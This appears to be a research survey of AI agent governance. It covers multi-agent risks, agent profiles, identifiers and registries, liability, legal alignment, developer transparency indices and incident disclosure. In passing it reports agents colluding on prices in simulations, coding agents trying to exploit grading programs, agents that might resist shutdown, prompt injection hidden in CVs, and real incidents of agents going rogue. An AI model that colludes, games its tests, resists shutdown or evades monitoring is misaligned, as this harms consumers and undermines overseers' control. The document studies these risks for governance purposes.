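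The newer evidence on collusion is thinner. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market with three agents. Collusion appeared in none of five runs with one set of prompts, and in three with another set that gave the agents a character that seeks long-term benefits. Language model agents can evidently learn to keep prices up, but whether they do seems to depend on fairly small differences in their instructions. Regulators should probably still give more weight to the German petrol stations, where real customers lost money.

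The closest thing to a real-world test of emergent agency has been Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it had more than two million registered agents. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. But *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the activity may only superficially imitate how people behave online. Even if the norms are real, enforcing a posting style falls far short of having a goal as a group.

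### Forty research directions

Hammond and colleagues list 40 research directions, three to six for each failure mode and risk factor, and group their main recommendations under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. They don't rank the 40 overall, but they do give a top priority for miscoordination and for selection pressures. For miscoordination, the priority is situations where agents can't simply talk, perhaps because a decision must be made too quickly or the information is private. For selection pressures, it is how training affects agents' ability and willingness to cooperate. For example, an agent rewarded for beating others might be more prone to conflict than one rewarded for its own score.

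For evaluation, the report recommends testing agents with many kinds of partner, including hostile ones, and simulating large populations. It is hard to know when to trust such simulations. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language model agents with people who had played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. The agents' collective results could look human even though the individual agents varied less than people and followed different rules. A simulation that reproduces collective results could therefore still be wrong about what would happen if conditions changed.

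The suggested mitigations range from practical to very theoretical. At the theoretical end, agents might read each other's code to check whether a promise is genuine, though Hammond and colleagues say this idea has yet to find practical applications. Agent identifiers are closer to use, and would let an agent build a reputation that it could lose. Stock exchanges already stop trading automatically when prices move too sharply, and the report suggests similar enforced pauses for other systems of agents. There is also some evidence that making sellers choose from a coarser set of prices hinders collusion. A regulator could try these last two ideas without first defining an agent.

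A company can't learn how its agent will treat a competitor's agent by testing only its own, so companies would have to test their agents together before release. However, they may not want to reveal unreleased products to each other. The report suggests that governments could help through their AI safety institutes, which seems a good use of them. When several agents have caused a harm together, courts could apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim claim the full amount from any one responsible party and leaves the parties to divide the cost among themselves. This only works if courts can identify a responsible person or company behind at least one of the agents, and as with the grocer's refrigerators, they may not be able to.

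## Academic agendas on describing agents, tracking them and assigning responsibility

Before a court can make anyone pay for harm an agent caused, someone has to work out what kind of system the agent was, whose it was, and who should have prevented the harm. Three academic papers from early 2025 each focus on one of these problems. None ranks its questions, though one explains what anyone ranking them would have to consider.

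An example from Kolt is useful for all three. A user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt takes this task from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The user doesn't say what the agent may sell, to whom, or how it may advertise. Suppose the agent decides to sell children's lamps.

### Four dimensions of an agent

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, starts from seven definitions of an agent that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity in all seven. They add generality, which some of the definitions leave out, and grade each of these four dimensions from 0 to 5.

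Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. The scale is adapted from one for driverless cars. At level 1, a system does a single task automatically while its principal directly oversees everything else. At level 5, it does everything without oversight, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider undesirable unless the system is contained, robustly aligned and limited in its abilities.

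Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and change its surroundings. It depends on how much the agent can change and how much those surroundings matter to people, so a program that recommends share trades has less efficacy than one that carries them out. Goal complexity rises with the number of steps, choices and competing aims, so choosing the right interest rate for a country is a more complex goal than turning off a light. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can do well. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, scores 1 for generality.

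The four levels make up an "agentic profile". The table compares the profile of a driverless Waymo car with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools such as a browser.

| Dimension | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car | What a higher level calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision | 4: drives itself, but may ask for help in unusual situations | Closer monitoring, and a way for people to override the agent |
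| Efficacy | 3: acts mainly through people, but can also operate software | 4: moves through real traffic | Stricter safety measures and impact assessments |
| Goal complexity | 4: coordinates several objectives | 4: balances safety, speed and comfort | Better methods for checking behaviour that people can't easily judge |
| Generality | 3: handles many kinds of task | 2: handles driving and navigation | Rules that apply across sectors |

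Claude and Waymo need different oversight, but a regulator who used a single score might treat them much the same, because their levels add up to 13 and 14. A road safety authority could deal with most of what a Waymo car might do, and would want to monitor it live. No single regulator covers everything Claude might do, because the same system can summarise a contract and fill in a visa application. This is probably the best argument for using a profile rather than a single score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the profile as a supplement to laws that sort AI systems by risk, such as the EU's AI Act, and to rules for particular sectors.

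A profile describes an agent as deployed, so two products built on the same model can have very different profiles. New tools can raise a model's efficacy, and memory can raise the complexity of the goals it can pursue. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore suggest reassessing agents regularly for each deployment.

### Problems with the profiles

Two assessors could easily assign the same system different levels. AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy, the same as Claude, because people start and end its games and handle technical faults. But it chooses every move itself, which could justify a 4. People also disagree about what autonomy is. Raji and Bashir found that several of the works they reviewed relied on a textbook by Russell and Norvig, who say that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it depends on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. By that standard, a program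 that pays the same invoice every month has almost no autonomy, even if it has run unsupervised for years.

A more serious problem is that the efficacy scale recognises only three kinds of environment: simulated ones, ones the agent can affect only through people, and physical ones. The lamp seller fits none of them. It orders stock, changes prices and pays suppliers online, which has real effects, but it does this without going through a person or handling a lamp. Many of the agents that companies now sell work this way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that Claude acts "primarily" through people but has some direct influence through software. They describe their efficacy levels as rough guides and suggest that later versions could include speed, scale and reversibility, all of which would matter for an online shop.

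The profile also doesn't show whether the agent behaves well, who controls it, or what happens when it interacts with other agents. An agent that sells lamps honestly and one that invents safety certificates for them could have identical profiles. A profile can indicate how much oversight an agent needs, but not whether anyone should use it.

Much of the research Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call for is about measurement. One way to measure goal complexity is to see how long people take to do the agent's tasks, as METR does. Efficacy might be measured by calculating how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. It is harder to decide when one agent has become a different agent. If the owner of the lamp-selling agent replaces its language model but keeps its memory and accounts, it is unclear whether last month's assessment still applies.

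### Infrastructure outside the agent

Even a perfect profile wouldn't tell an injured customer whose agent sold the lamp. Chan and colleagues treat this as a matter of agent infrastructure, by which they mean technical systems and shared protocols that sit outside agents and shape their dealings with the world. They compare it to road safety. Lessons can make each driver better, but a city also needs traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They sort nine kinds of infrastructure by function:

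- **Attribution** connects actions and information to a particular agent or person. It includes tying an agent to a legal identity, certifying facts about the agent, and giving it an identifier.
- **Interaction** shapes how agents deal with others. It includes separate channels for agent traffic, oversight layers that let someone step in, protocols for agents to communicate, and commitment devices.
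- **Response** deals with harm, through incident reporting and rollback.

For each kind, Chan and colleagues discuss uses, existing alternatives, obstacles to adoption, limits and open questions. A graduate student looking for a project would get more from this paper than from the other two.

Suppose the lamp seller creates several helper agents, one to register extra seller accounts and the rest to post fake reviews on different websites. Each website's operator sees only part of the scheme. Agents' login tokens each work for only one service, and internet addresses can change or be shared by several users. An agent identifier could link the helpers to the agent that created them and let the operators discover that they have the same problem.

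The identifier would belong to an instance, meaning a running copy of an agent with its own user, history, memory and tools. This matters because thousands of people may use the same product, and only one of them may have told it to sell lamps by any means. The identifier could also point to the agent's certificates and, where appropriate, to a legal identity.

Chan and colleagues list eight research questions about identifiers for AI agents. Some concern where the law or a website should require identifiers, what information they should hold, and when they should be traceable to the user. Others concern what people do with them, such as whether a customer who has an agent's identifier should be allowed to contact the agent. The rest are about how to get agents to use identifiers, how identifiers would fit with existing tools for investigating incidents, whether they need a registry or a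 review system, and how to avoid abuse and the known weaknesses of similar systems on the internet.

### What identifiers can't do

An identifier can help an attacker too. If someone leaks records showing which websites a valuable agent visits most, an attacker knows where to plant a prompt injection. Criminals can also steal identifiers. Linking identifiers to people could threaten anonymity, as Joshi warned. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name, much as an internet provider can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. It would still be difficult to decide who may ask for the name and under what conditions.

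A certificate attached to an identifier may be worthless or even misleading. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, perhaps because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified, as the lamp seller would.

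Getting agents to carry identifiers is also difficult. Some platforms have a clear reason to want them. One man defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using fake accounts to stream music he had generated. But a website used by both agents and ordinary software can't block every program without an identifier, because ordinary software doesn't have one. A separate channel for agents would help, and agents might use it if it were faster and easier than pages designed for people. Chan and colleagues warned in January 2025 that this incentive might not last, because agents still struggled with ordinary websites but might soon improve. Agents have since become much better at using ordinary software, so a separate channel now gives them less of an advantage.

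That warning is about as close as the paper comes to calling anything urgent. Chan and colleagues also note that the infrastructure needs wide adoption and that the best choice depends on the threat. Communication protocols and commitment devices mainly help agents cooperate, oversight layers and rollback are most useful against misuse and misalignment, and identifiers help with both. The paper concentrates on agents that work in digital environments, so a Waymo car is largely outside its scope. It also says little about the rules that the infrastructure would serve. For instance, rollback can cancel a lamp order, but someone else has to decide when a customer is entitled to cancel.

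### Registers of agents in 2026

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a more definite answer to the question about a registry, proposing that every agent involved in "consequential activity" be registered. Each entry would link the agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority, and participating services would refuse any unregistered agent. Early registration would matter because the register would have no record of who authorised an agent's actions before it was registered. The scheme would not stop an unregistered agent from breaking into a computer, and its power to exclude such agents depends on how many services take part, so it does not avoid the adoption problem that Chan and colleagues identified.

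China has gone further towards building an identity system for agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. A joint venture majority-owned by the State Information Center runs it and uses the national online authentication service to tie agents to people. Users can authenticate anonymously but must go through a procedure for each agent, which makes the system less convenient but attribution more reliable. The designers promise to report after the launch on what proved hardest, such as getting users to understand the anonymous option or persuading developers to adopt the system, which would be more useful than another theoretical proposal.

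A government register goes further than Chan and colleagues recommend. They want it to be possible to link an agent to a person, but not necessarily compulsory. An anonymous option may reassure a user who doesn't want a shop to know her name, but it is less reassuring if she is worried about the government that runs the system.

Work on what to do after something goes wrong has made less progress. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts much the same three functions and describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. According to Chocron and colleagues, victims of agents that scrape websites or run fake accounts face the same tracing problem as Hugging Face did.

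### Why the usual ways to manage an agent may fail

If the customer does find the lamp seller's owner, the next question is whether the owner could have controlled it. Economists would see a principal-agent problem here. Someone who delegates work can't observe everything the other party knows and does, and the two may want different things. Kolt combines this theory with the law of agency to identify four difficulties, all of which the lamp seller has:

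- **Information:** The owner can't easily tell in advance whether a general-purpose agent can run a shop, or afterwards whether it ran the shop honestly.
- **Authority:** The instruction to make $1 million leaves the agent to decide what it is allowed to do.
- **Loyalty:** A company with its own commercial interests built the agent, so it may not always serve the owner.
- **Delegation:** The agent may pass work to helpers, and it isn't clear whether they should report to it or to the owner. A human agent can usually appoint a helper only with the principal's consent or in an emergency.

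With a human manager, the owner would rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three may work badly for AI agents.

An owner can give a human manager a share of the profits, but software has no use for money unless someone designs it to value money. The philosopher Matthew Oliver has pointed out that doing so could backfire, because an agent that cared about its own wealth would have a conflict of interest with its owner. Kolt adds that incentives may target the wrong problem, since human agents often cause harm because they are disloyal, whereas AI agents often cause it because they aren't good enough at an unfamiliar task. That description was fair in January 2025 but is less accurate now. The coding agents that Desai and colleagues tested in 2026 sometimes tried to exploit the grading program, which takes considerable competence.

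Monitoring is difficult because the lamp-selling agent might change thousands of prices in the time it takes the owner to review one. Even with unlimited time, the owner may not know whether a price was sensible. Kolt cites three legal scholars who object that it makes little sense to rely on people to supervise a system designed to outperform them. Other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, but they might share the agent's weaknesses, and people who trusted them would stop checking for themselves. Monitoring also only finds problems, and someone still has to act on them.

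Enforcement usually means dismissing, punishing or shaming the offender. Shutting down the lamp-selling agent would work, unless the business could not run without it or the agent could resist. Fines and public disgrace would not deter it. A designer could try to make agents value their freedom so that the law could threaten to take it away, but this would give them a reason to resist being shut down.

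These arguments are strong, but they are mostly about influencing the agent itself. Money still motivates the company that built it, so a fine that has no effect on the lamp-selling agent could persuade its developer to test the next version more carefully. Much of what Kolt proposes relies on developers responding in this way.

### Inclusivity, visibility and liability

Kolt's first proposal, inclusivity, is that agents should serve interests beyond those of their users. A lamp-selling agent that served only its owner might charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy from a supplier that pollutes a river. But it is hard to decide whose interests count, since one company could run both the agent selling a lamp and the agent negotiating to buy it. Kolt leaves open how much weight the developer's commercial interests should get and what to do when users want incompatible things.

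This proposal appears to conflict with the duty of loyalty that Stanford HAI has suggested. The nurse with the car insurance would like her assistant to be more single-minded on her behalf. The two ideas are compatible if each protects against a different party. A lawyer puts a client's interests ahead of the law firm's but may not help the client commit fraud. An agent could similarly favour its user over its provider while refusing to harm outsiders.

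To make agents more visible, Kolt supports the same identifiers, monitoring and logs as the CSET workshop, and would also give outside auditors more access to the underlying models, including their code and training data. Agents are easier to observe than human employees in one respect, because developers can make them record everything they do and can read the intermediate steps they write out while planning. But those steps may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

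On liability, Kolt asks who should pay, in what circumstances, and what standard of care should apply. Suppose an AI agent selling lamps falsely tells customers that a lamp has passed a fire safety test, and the lamp starts a fire. Simply applying agency law could reward owners for neglecting supervision, because a principal's liability depends partly on control. An owner who left the agent unsupervised might owe less than one who checked on it every day. Kolt would instead consider who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The developer may have known from its own tests that the agent made false claims, and the owner could have required approval for safety statements. But the developer is likely to have far more money, so a court that gave much weight to resources might make it pay for the owner's carelessness.

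Agency law is more helpful on when someone should be liable. A principal can be liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and a similar rule could cover the companies that design and deploy AI agents. But this liability applies only to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits such unpredictable systems. People harmed by an agent's unforeseeable mistakes could go uncompensated if the limit stays, but without it companies could be liable for harms that no reasonable test would have revealed.

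The standard of care involves another trade-off. The law holds specialists to a higher standard, so an agent built to sell electrical goods might have to meet a stricter one than a general-purpose agent doing the same job. Kolt points out that this seemingly fair rule could lead companies such as OpenAI and Google to avoid building specialist agents, leaving them to smaller firms that might make them less safe.

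Kolt does not settle how a court should rule on the lamp fire. Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems, but leaves open whether that law applies to AI agents and whether an agent could be a legal person. The main legal source is American, so a court elsewhere might start from different rules.

### Building the law into agents

The most important follow-up is *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which surveys attempts to design AI systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods. If fining an agent doesn't work, it could at least be designed to obey the law. The paper's 17 authors include Kasirzadeh, Gabriel and three of Chan's collaborators on infrastructure.

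The simplest approach is to make an agent follow the rules that would apply to a person. An agent selling lamps would then refuse to invent a safety test, even if fraud law didn't strictly apply to software. This approach also partly answers the question of whose interests an agent should serve, because elected legislatures have already settled some conflicts between those interests. Kolt and colleagues consider the rules made by legislatures in a democracy more legitimate than a policy written by an AI company.

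An agent could also borrow lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear instructions, such as looking at earlier cases or asking what a rule was for. Or designers could model an agent's role on a legal relationship, so that a financial assistant, for example, would act only within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when it was unsure. This part of the agenda is fairly concrete because researchers could test how often the assistant exceeded its authority in unfamiliar situations and how often it asked for clarification.

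It is less clear which law the agent should follow. The lamp seller's owner might live in Leeds, its servers might be in Virginia, and the fire might happen in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could use location data and an up-to-date legal database to work this out, but lawyers often find such questions difficult.

The survey ends with nine open questions in three groups, again without ranking them. They include whether laws written for people suit AI systems, whether developers could game the tests, and what an agent should do about an unjust law. Kolt and colleagues treat legal compliance as a minimum. Much harmful behaviour is legal, and breaking a minor rule is sometimes right, as in an emergency. They also say the approach does not replace regulation of the companies involved. That is sensible, because a company that makes money from an agent that sells lamps dishonestly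 has little reason to build an honest one unless required to.

Agents may also come to influence the law they are supposed to follow. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects them to make contracts, bring disputes to court, and help to write, interpret and enforce legal rules. Aligning agents with the law would then be a weaker safeguard, because the agents would have helped to shape it. Kolt hopes that people and agents can reshape the law together without people losing control of it. The problem is still some way off for the lamp seller, which can't itself sue a supplier that fails to deliver and would need its owner to do so.

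## The AI Agent Index and the gaps in what developers disclose

Suppose the nurse in Leeds wants to know whether anyone outside the company has tested her insurance assistant for safety. A research agenda might include the question of whether the law should require such tests, while an index would record whether the company has published any. Its compilers look for the same facts about many products, so an empty column marks a question that outsiders can't yet answer. If few developers disclose who tested their agents, nobody can tell from public information whether externally tested agents cause fewer accidents.

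*The AI Agent Index* (Casper and colleagues, February 2025) applied this method to agents already in use. It records each agent's intended uses, its components (such as the underlying model and tools), and how the developer manages risk, including any safety policy or external evaluation. The information came from public documents and correspondence with developers. Developers generally shared plenty about what their agents could do but much less about safety.

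*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) covers a smaller set of prominent agents. It describes each agent's origins, design, capabilities, safety features and place in the wider ecosystem. Developers could again comment by email, but most still shared little about safety, evaluations or effects on society.

This has legal as well as academic consequences. The CSET workshop noted that normal industry practice can influence a jury deciding whether a company was careless. If developers don't publish how they test their agents, an injured customer will find it hard to show before suing that the developer of her AI assistant did less testing than others.

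### How researchers fill in an index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) produced a similar index of AI companies, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their flagship foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 entries. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion.

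The team then sent every company its draft scores and gave it a week for a first reply. The average company clarified, corrected or updated about 19 entries, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. The draft scores had made the industry look more secretive than it was.

The scores also depended on who wrote the report. Of the 23 companies the team contacted, only seven submitted their own. The researchers compiled reports on another six, and these scored about half as high. Wan and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. Companies that write their own reports can include facts they have never published, and companies that refuse to write one may be more secretive in general.

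Some published information is hard to find. For those six companies, the team also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. For each company, the agent found more relevant information than the researchers on an average of 13 indicators and less on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and spotting this often took an expert.

In the final results, the average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. As in the AI Agent Index, companies disclosed more about what their models could do than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities because good test results help to sell a model,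 whereas a report about its risks could help someone sue.

These figures can't substitute for figures about agents. Only one of the 100 indicators is specifically about agents, and it covers which agent protocols the model supports. The scores are also for companies that develop models, while the nurse's assistant may come from a company that connected someone else's model to her bank account. IBM could publish everything about how it trained a model without revealing whether a product built on it asks for approval before making a payment.

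### Whether disclosure is improving

Readers can't tell from the overall shares in the two editions of the AI Agent Index whether developers have become more open, because the editions cover different samples.

Comparing overall shares between editions can mislead when the mix of agents changes. Suppose six of an index's ten agents from large companies have a published safety policy, as do two of its 40 agents from start-ups. The overall share is 16%. If the next edition drops the start-ups, the share rises to 60%, although nobody has published anything new. A fair comparison would include only agents that appear in both editions and only questions that kept the same meaning. Even then, a developer could have replaced a product's model and given it new tools while keeping the product's name.

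Wan and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Their average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two averages are hard to compare because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, some others had become stricter, only nine were unchanged, and the list of companies was different. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years got lower scores, which is better evidence of a decline but could still reflect changes in the indicators as well as in the companies' behaviour.

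The most convincing evidence of gaps in disclosure is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the amount of data it had used for training. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. The AI Agent Index could look for similar changes, since comparing a developer's disclosures over time doesn't depend on which other developers are in the sample. If a developer published an external evaluation of one version of an agent but not of the next, a reader would learn more from that than from an industry average.

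### What an empty entry means

An agent with an empty entry under external evaluation may still have been tested. The developer may have commissioned a test and kept the results private, or published them somewhere the researchers didn't look.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept the eight promises that the White House began collecting in 2023. A score of zero on an indicator means only that they found no adequate public evidence from the company. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

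Wang and colleagues gave 11 AI companies a zero for model security, but this doesn't show that the companies left their models unguarded. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, so a company could have had excellent security and still scored zero. The security promise hardly applied to some of the 11, because they mostly don't develop models. The researchers also left out leaks and news reports, which was fair to the companies but meant that only they could supply the missing information.

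A year later, more companies disclosed how they protect model weights. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they studied did so, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. Some of the companies that had disclosed nothing earlier therefore probably already had protections. However, the two studies cover different companies, and some may have improved their security in the meantime.

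The opposite mistake is to treat a filled entry as proof of good work. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 fact sheets that companies had completed to sell AI systems to American state and local governments. The form has 23 open questions, including one about performance. Twenty-one fact sheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. One company that did give a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the test contained.

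The systems in that study weren't necessarily agents, but the same problem applies to agents. A yes under "safety policy" shows only that someone wrote a policy, not that the policy is any good or that the assistant's developers followed it when they decided which purchases need approval. Only three of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored had published evaluations of whether their models' safeguards worked.

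An index can reduce the confusion by recording different kinds of missing information separately. A developer that says it did no external testing has given a useful answer, even if a worrying one, and should be recorded differently from one that never replied. It also helps to record when a company doesn't have the information. For example, a company that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used. Wan and colleagues now give credit to a company that admits it lacks the information and names who has it.

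### Why developers withhold information

Companies' reasons for withholding information vary a lot in quality. Anthropic's entry has the same general explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary and withholding it protected competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 33. Google withheld information on 30 but sometimes gave more specific reasons. It argued that details of its training data could help someone poison the data, and that figures on computing power could help competitors or attackers reverse-engineer its models.

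Security is also a reasonable concern when disclosing details about agents. If the nurse's provider published the exact rules for when her assistant asks for approval, a fraudster could keep every theft just below the limit. But the provider could still disclose that an outside firm had tested those rules, when it did so, and roughly what it found. Anthropic and Google disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights to earn the point for it, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. A company can evidently describe its security in general terms without helping attackers much.

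The smaller companies that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed had different worries. They pointed out that anything they write to a public agency may become available under public records laws, where a competitor can read it. Several also said they couldn't answer some of the questions because they had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data that model was trained on.

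This last problem may be the hardest to solve for agents, since many builders use a model they did not train. The company behind the nurse's assistant can't describe safety tests that its supplier has kept private, even if it wants to. Pressing the builder harder would only produce vaguer answers. The supplier would have to pass the information on, perhaps as a condition of selling to companies that handle people's money.

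Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies can have legitimate reasons to keep their training data private, including security and intellectual property, but add that secrecy can also conceal bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material. An outsider can't tell which reason explains a particular company's secrecy, so someone has to see the information to judge whether withholding it is justified.

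One solution is for companies to give governments information that they withhold from the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies could share sensitive commercial information with officials at little risk, provided the officials keep it secure. The extra work might be modest, because companies already produce much of this information for their own use. The report also points out that transparency alone doesn't compensate people who have been harmed.

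Another option is to rely less on what companies write about themselves. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating a fact sheet as the start of a conversation and combining it with independent audits, trials or tests of the system. A city that wants to buy an agent could ask to try it on old cases before signing a contract. The nurse doesn't have that bargaining power, so she would depend on a regulator or a consumer group to test an agent for her.

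### What the law makes public

California's 2025 act on frontier models, SB 53, requires some of this disclosure. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. They can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

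This should fill some empty entries in an index of models but will do less for an index of agents. The nurse's assistant could become considerably riskier when its builder connects it to her bank account, even though it still runs on the same model. An assessment of catastrophic risk is also unlikely to cover whether the assistant buys the wrong insurance.

The act treats incidents differently from routine reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that reports of critical safety incidents go to the state, which can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption addresses the objection that competitors could read them, and it may make companies more candid. But it also means that researchers compiling an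 index could miss a serious incident that several officials know about.

For now, much of what the public learns about agent incidents depends on companies and journalists. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published reports of six other incidents, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also began introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The bad publicity may have sped up these changes, although OpenAI could already have been preparing the framework.

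In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. An index compiled that summer could not have included them, even if OpenAI had cooperated fully. A company can only report incidents it has noticed, so a duty to report needs to come with activity logs and someone to review them.

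## How the classifications compare, with one incident worked through each

Many groups that have written about agents want them to keep activity logs, but each classifies the logs differently. Toner and colleagues reported that the CSET workshop divided measures by type, so a log is a technical guardrail and a law requiring one would be a legal guardrail. IAPS divided measures by outcome, so the log and the law could belong in the same category if both help people see what agents do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* divided shared technical systems by function.

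*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* sorts agents by their properties, while Hammond and colleagues sort failures by how agents interact and what causes the failure. Kolt starts from the difficulties of delegating work. CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute start from the people whose rights or interests an assistant might harm. None of them sorts measures, so they don't really conflict with CSET about where a log belongs.

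*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) sorts measures by where they act. A program inside the agent that watches for prompt injection acts on the system, a protocol through which two agents communicate acts on the infrastructure, and a button that interrupts the agent acts through the user interface. Partnership on AI sorts 12 main questions and 45 more detailed ones by whether policymakers need them to understand the basics of agents, assess their effects, or find evidence about which interventions work.

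### A scheme built on legal duties

*Ahead of the Curve* (2025), a report by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, starts from the law and examines how the EU's AI Act applies to agents. The report has four pillars: risk assessment, transparency tools, technical deployment controls and human oversight. These are close to what CSET and IAPS had already proposed. Its division of duties among three parties is more useful. The model provider supplies the language model and builds the basic safety tools. The system provider turns the model into an agent and adapts the tools to the agent's job, and the deployer applies them while using the agent.

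Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen job applications. The model provider might test how easily an applicant could manipulate the model with text hidden in a CV. The system provider could add a step that holds every rejection for approval, and the employer would need to give someone the time and authority to overrule the agent. If the agent still rejects a good candidate for a bad reason, an investigator knows what to ask each company. Readers of the IAPS guide have to work out those questions themselves.

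In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that the EU AI Act does not define "agent" but regulates models and AI systems separately. An agent built on another company's model therefore falls under two sets of rules, and a different company may be responsible for each. Most of the duties for AI systems apply only to those the Act classes as high-risk. The screening agent is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list, but an agent that answers customers and issues refunds usually isn't.

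Even the employer does not yet have to meet the EU's high-risk duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For now, much of what The Future Society asks of system providers and deployers is closer to advice than to law, although data protection law already applies.

Nannini and colleagues quote The Future Society's own conclusion that the technical standards being written for the Act "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They add that as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

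Gardhouse and colleagues, two of whom work at The Future Society, go further and argue that the Act assumes stable systems and clearly separated roles, and that agents fit neither assumption well. Each company also depends on information from the company before it in the chain. The employer can't supervise the screening agent properly if the system provider hasn't explained when it fails, and the system provider may not know because the model provider never told it. Dividing the duties is still better than leaving them unassigned, but it doesn't give the companies the information they need to carry them out.

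### Where an activity log ends up

The table shows how nine schemes classify two measures, an activity log and a way to stop an agent. Where a document has no entry for a measure, the table gives the closest fit.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Activity log | Way to stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and colleagues | Measures, by type of guardrail | Technical guardrail, for visibility | Technical guardrail, for control |
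| IAPS | Measures, by outcome | Visibility | Control |
| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | Shared systems, by function | No entry; supports incident reporting, under response | Oversight layers, under interaction |
| *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* | Agents, by property | No entry; more autonomy calls for closer monitoring | No entry; more autonomy calls for a human override |
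| Kolt | Difficulties of delegation, and responses to them | Visibility | Enforcement |
| Hammond and colleagues | Failures, by type and cause | No entry; could help trace an attack that spreads between agents | Enforced pauses, for destabilising dynamics |
| CDT | Concerns about users | Privacy, as a risk; responsibility, as evidence | Control |
| The Future Society | Legal duties, by pillar and by party | Transparency tools | Technical deployment controls or human oversight |
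| *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* | Measures, by where they act | Depends on who keeps the log and who can see it | User interface |

Several rows put the log under visibility, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, to a fair extent, the same people carried one good idea from one work to the next. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had already grouped agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as three ways to find out who uses agents, and where, why and how. The CSET report lists the same three under visibility. Kolt and Lewis Hammond, who led the report on interacting agents, both helped write the 2024 paper.

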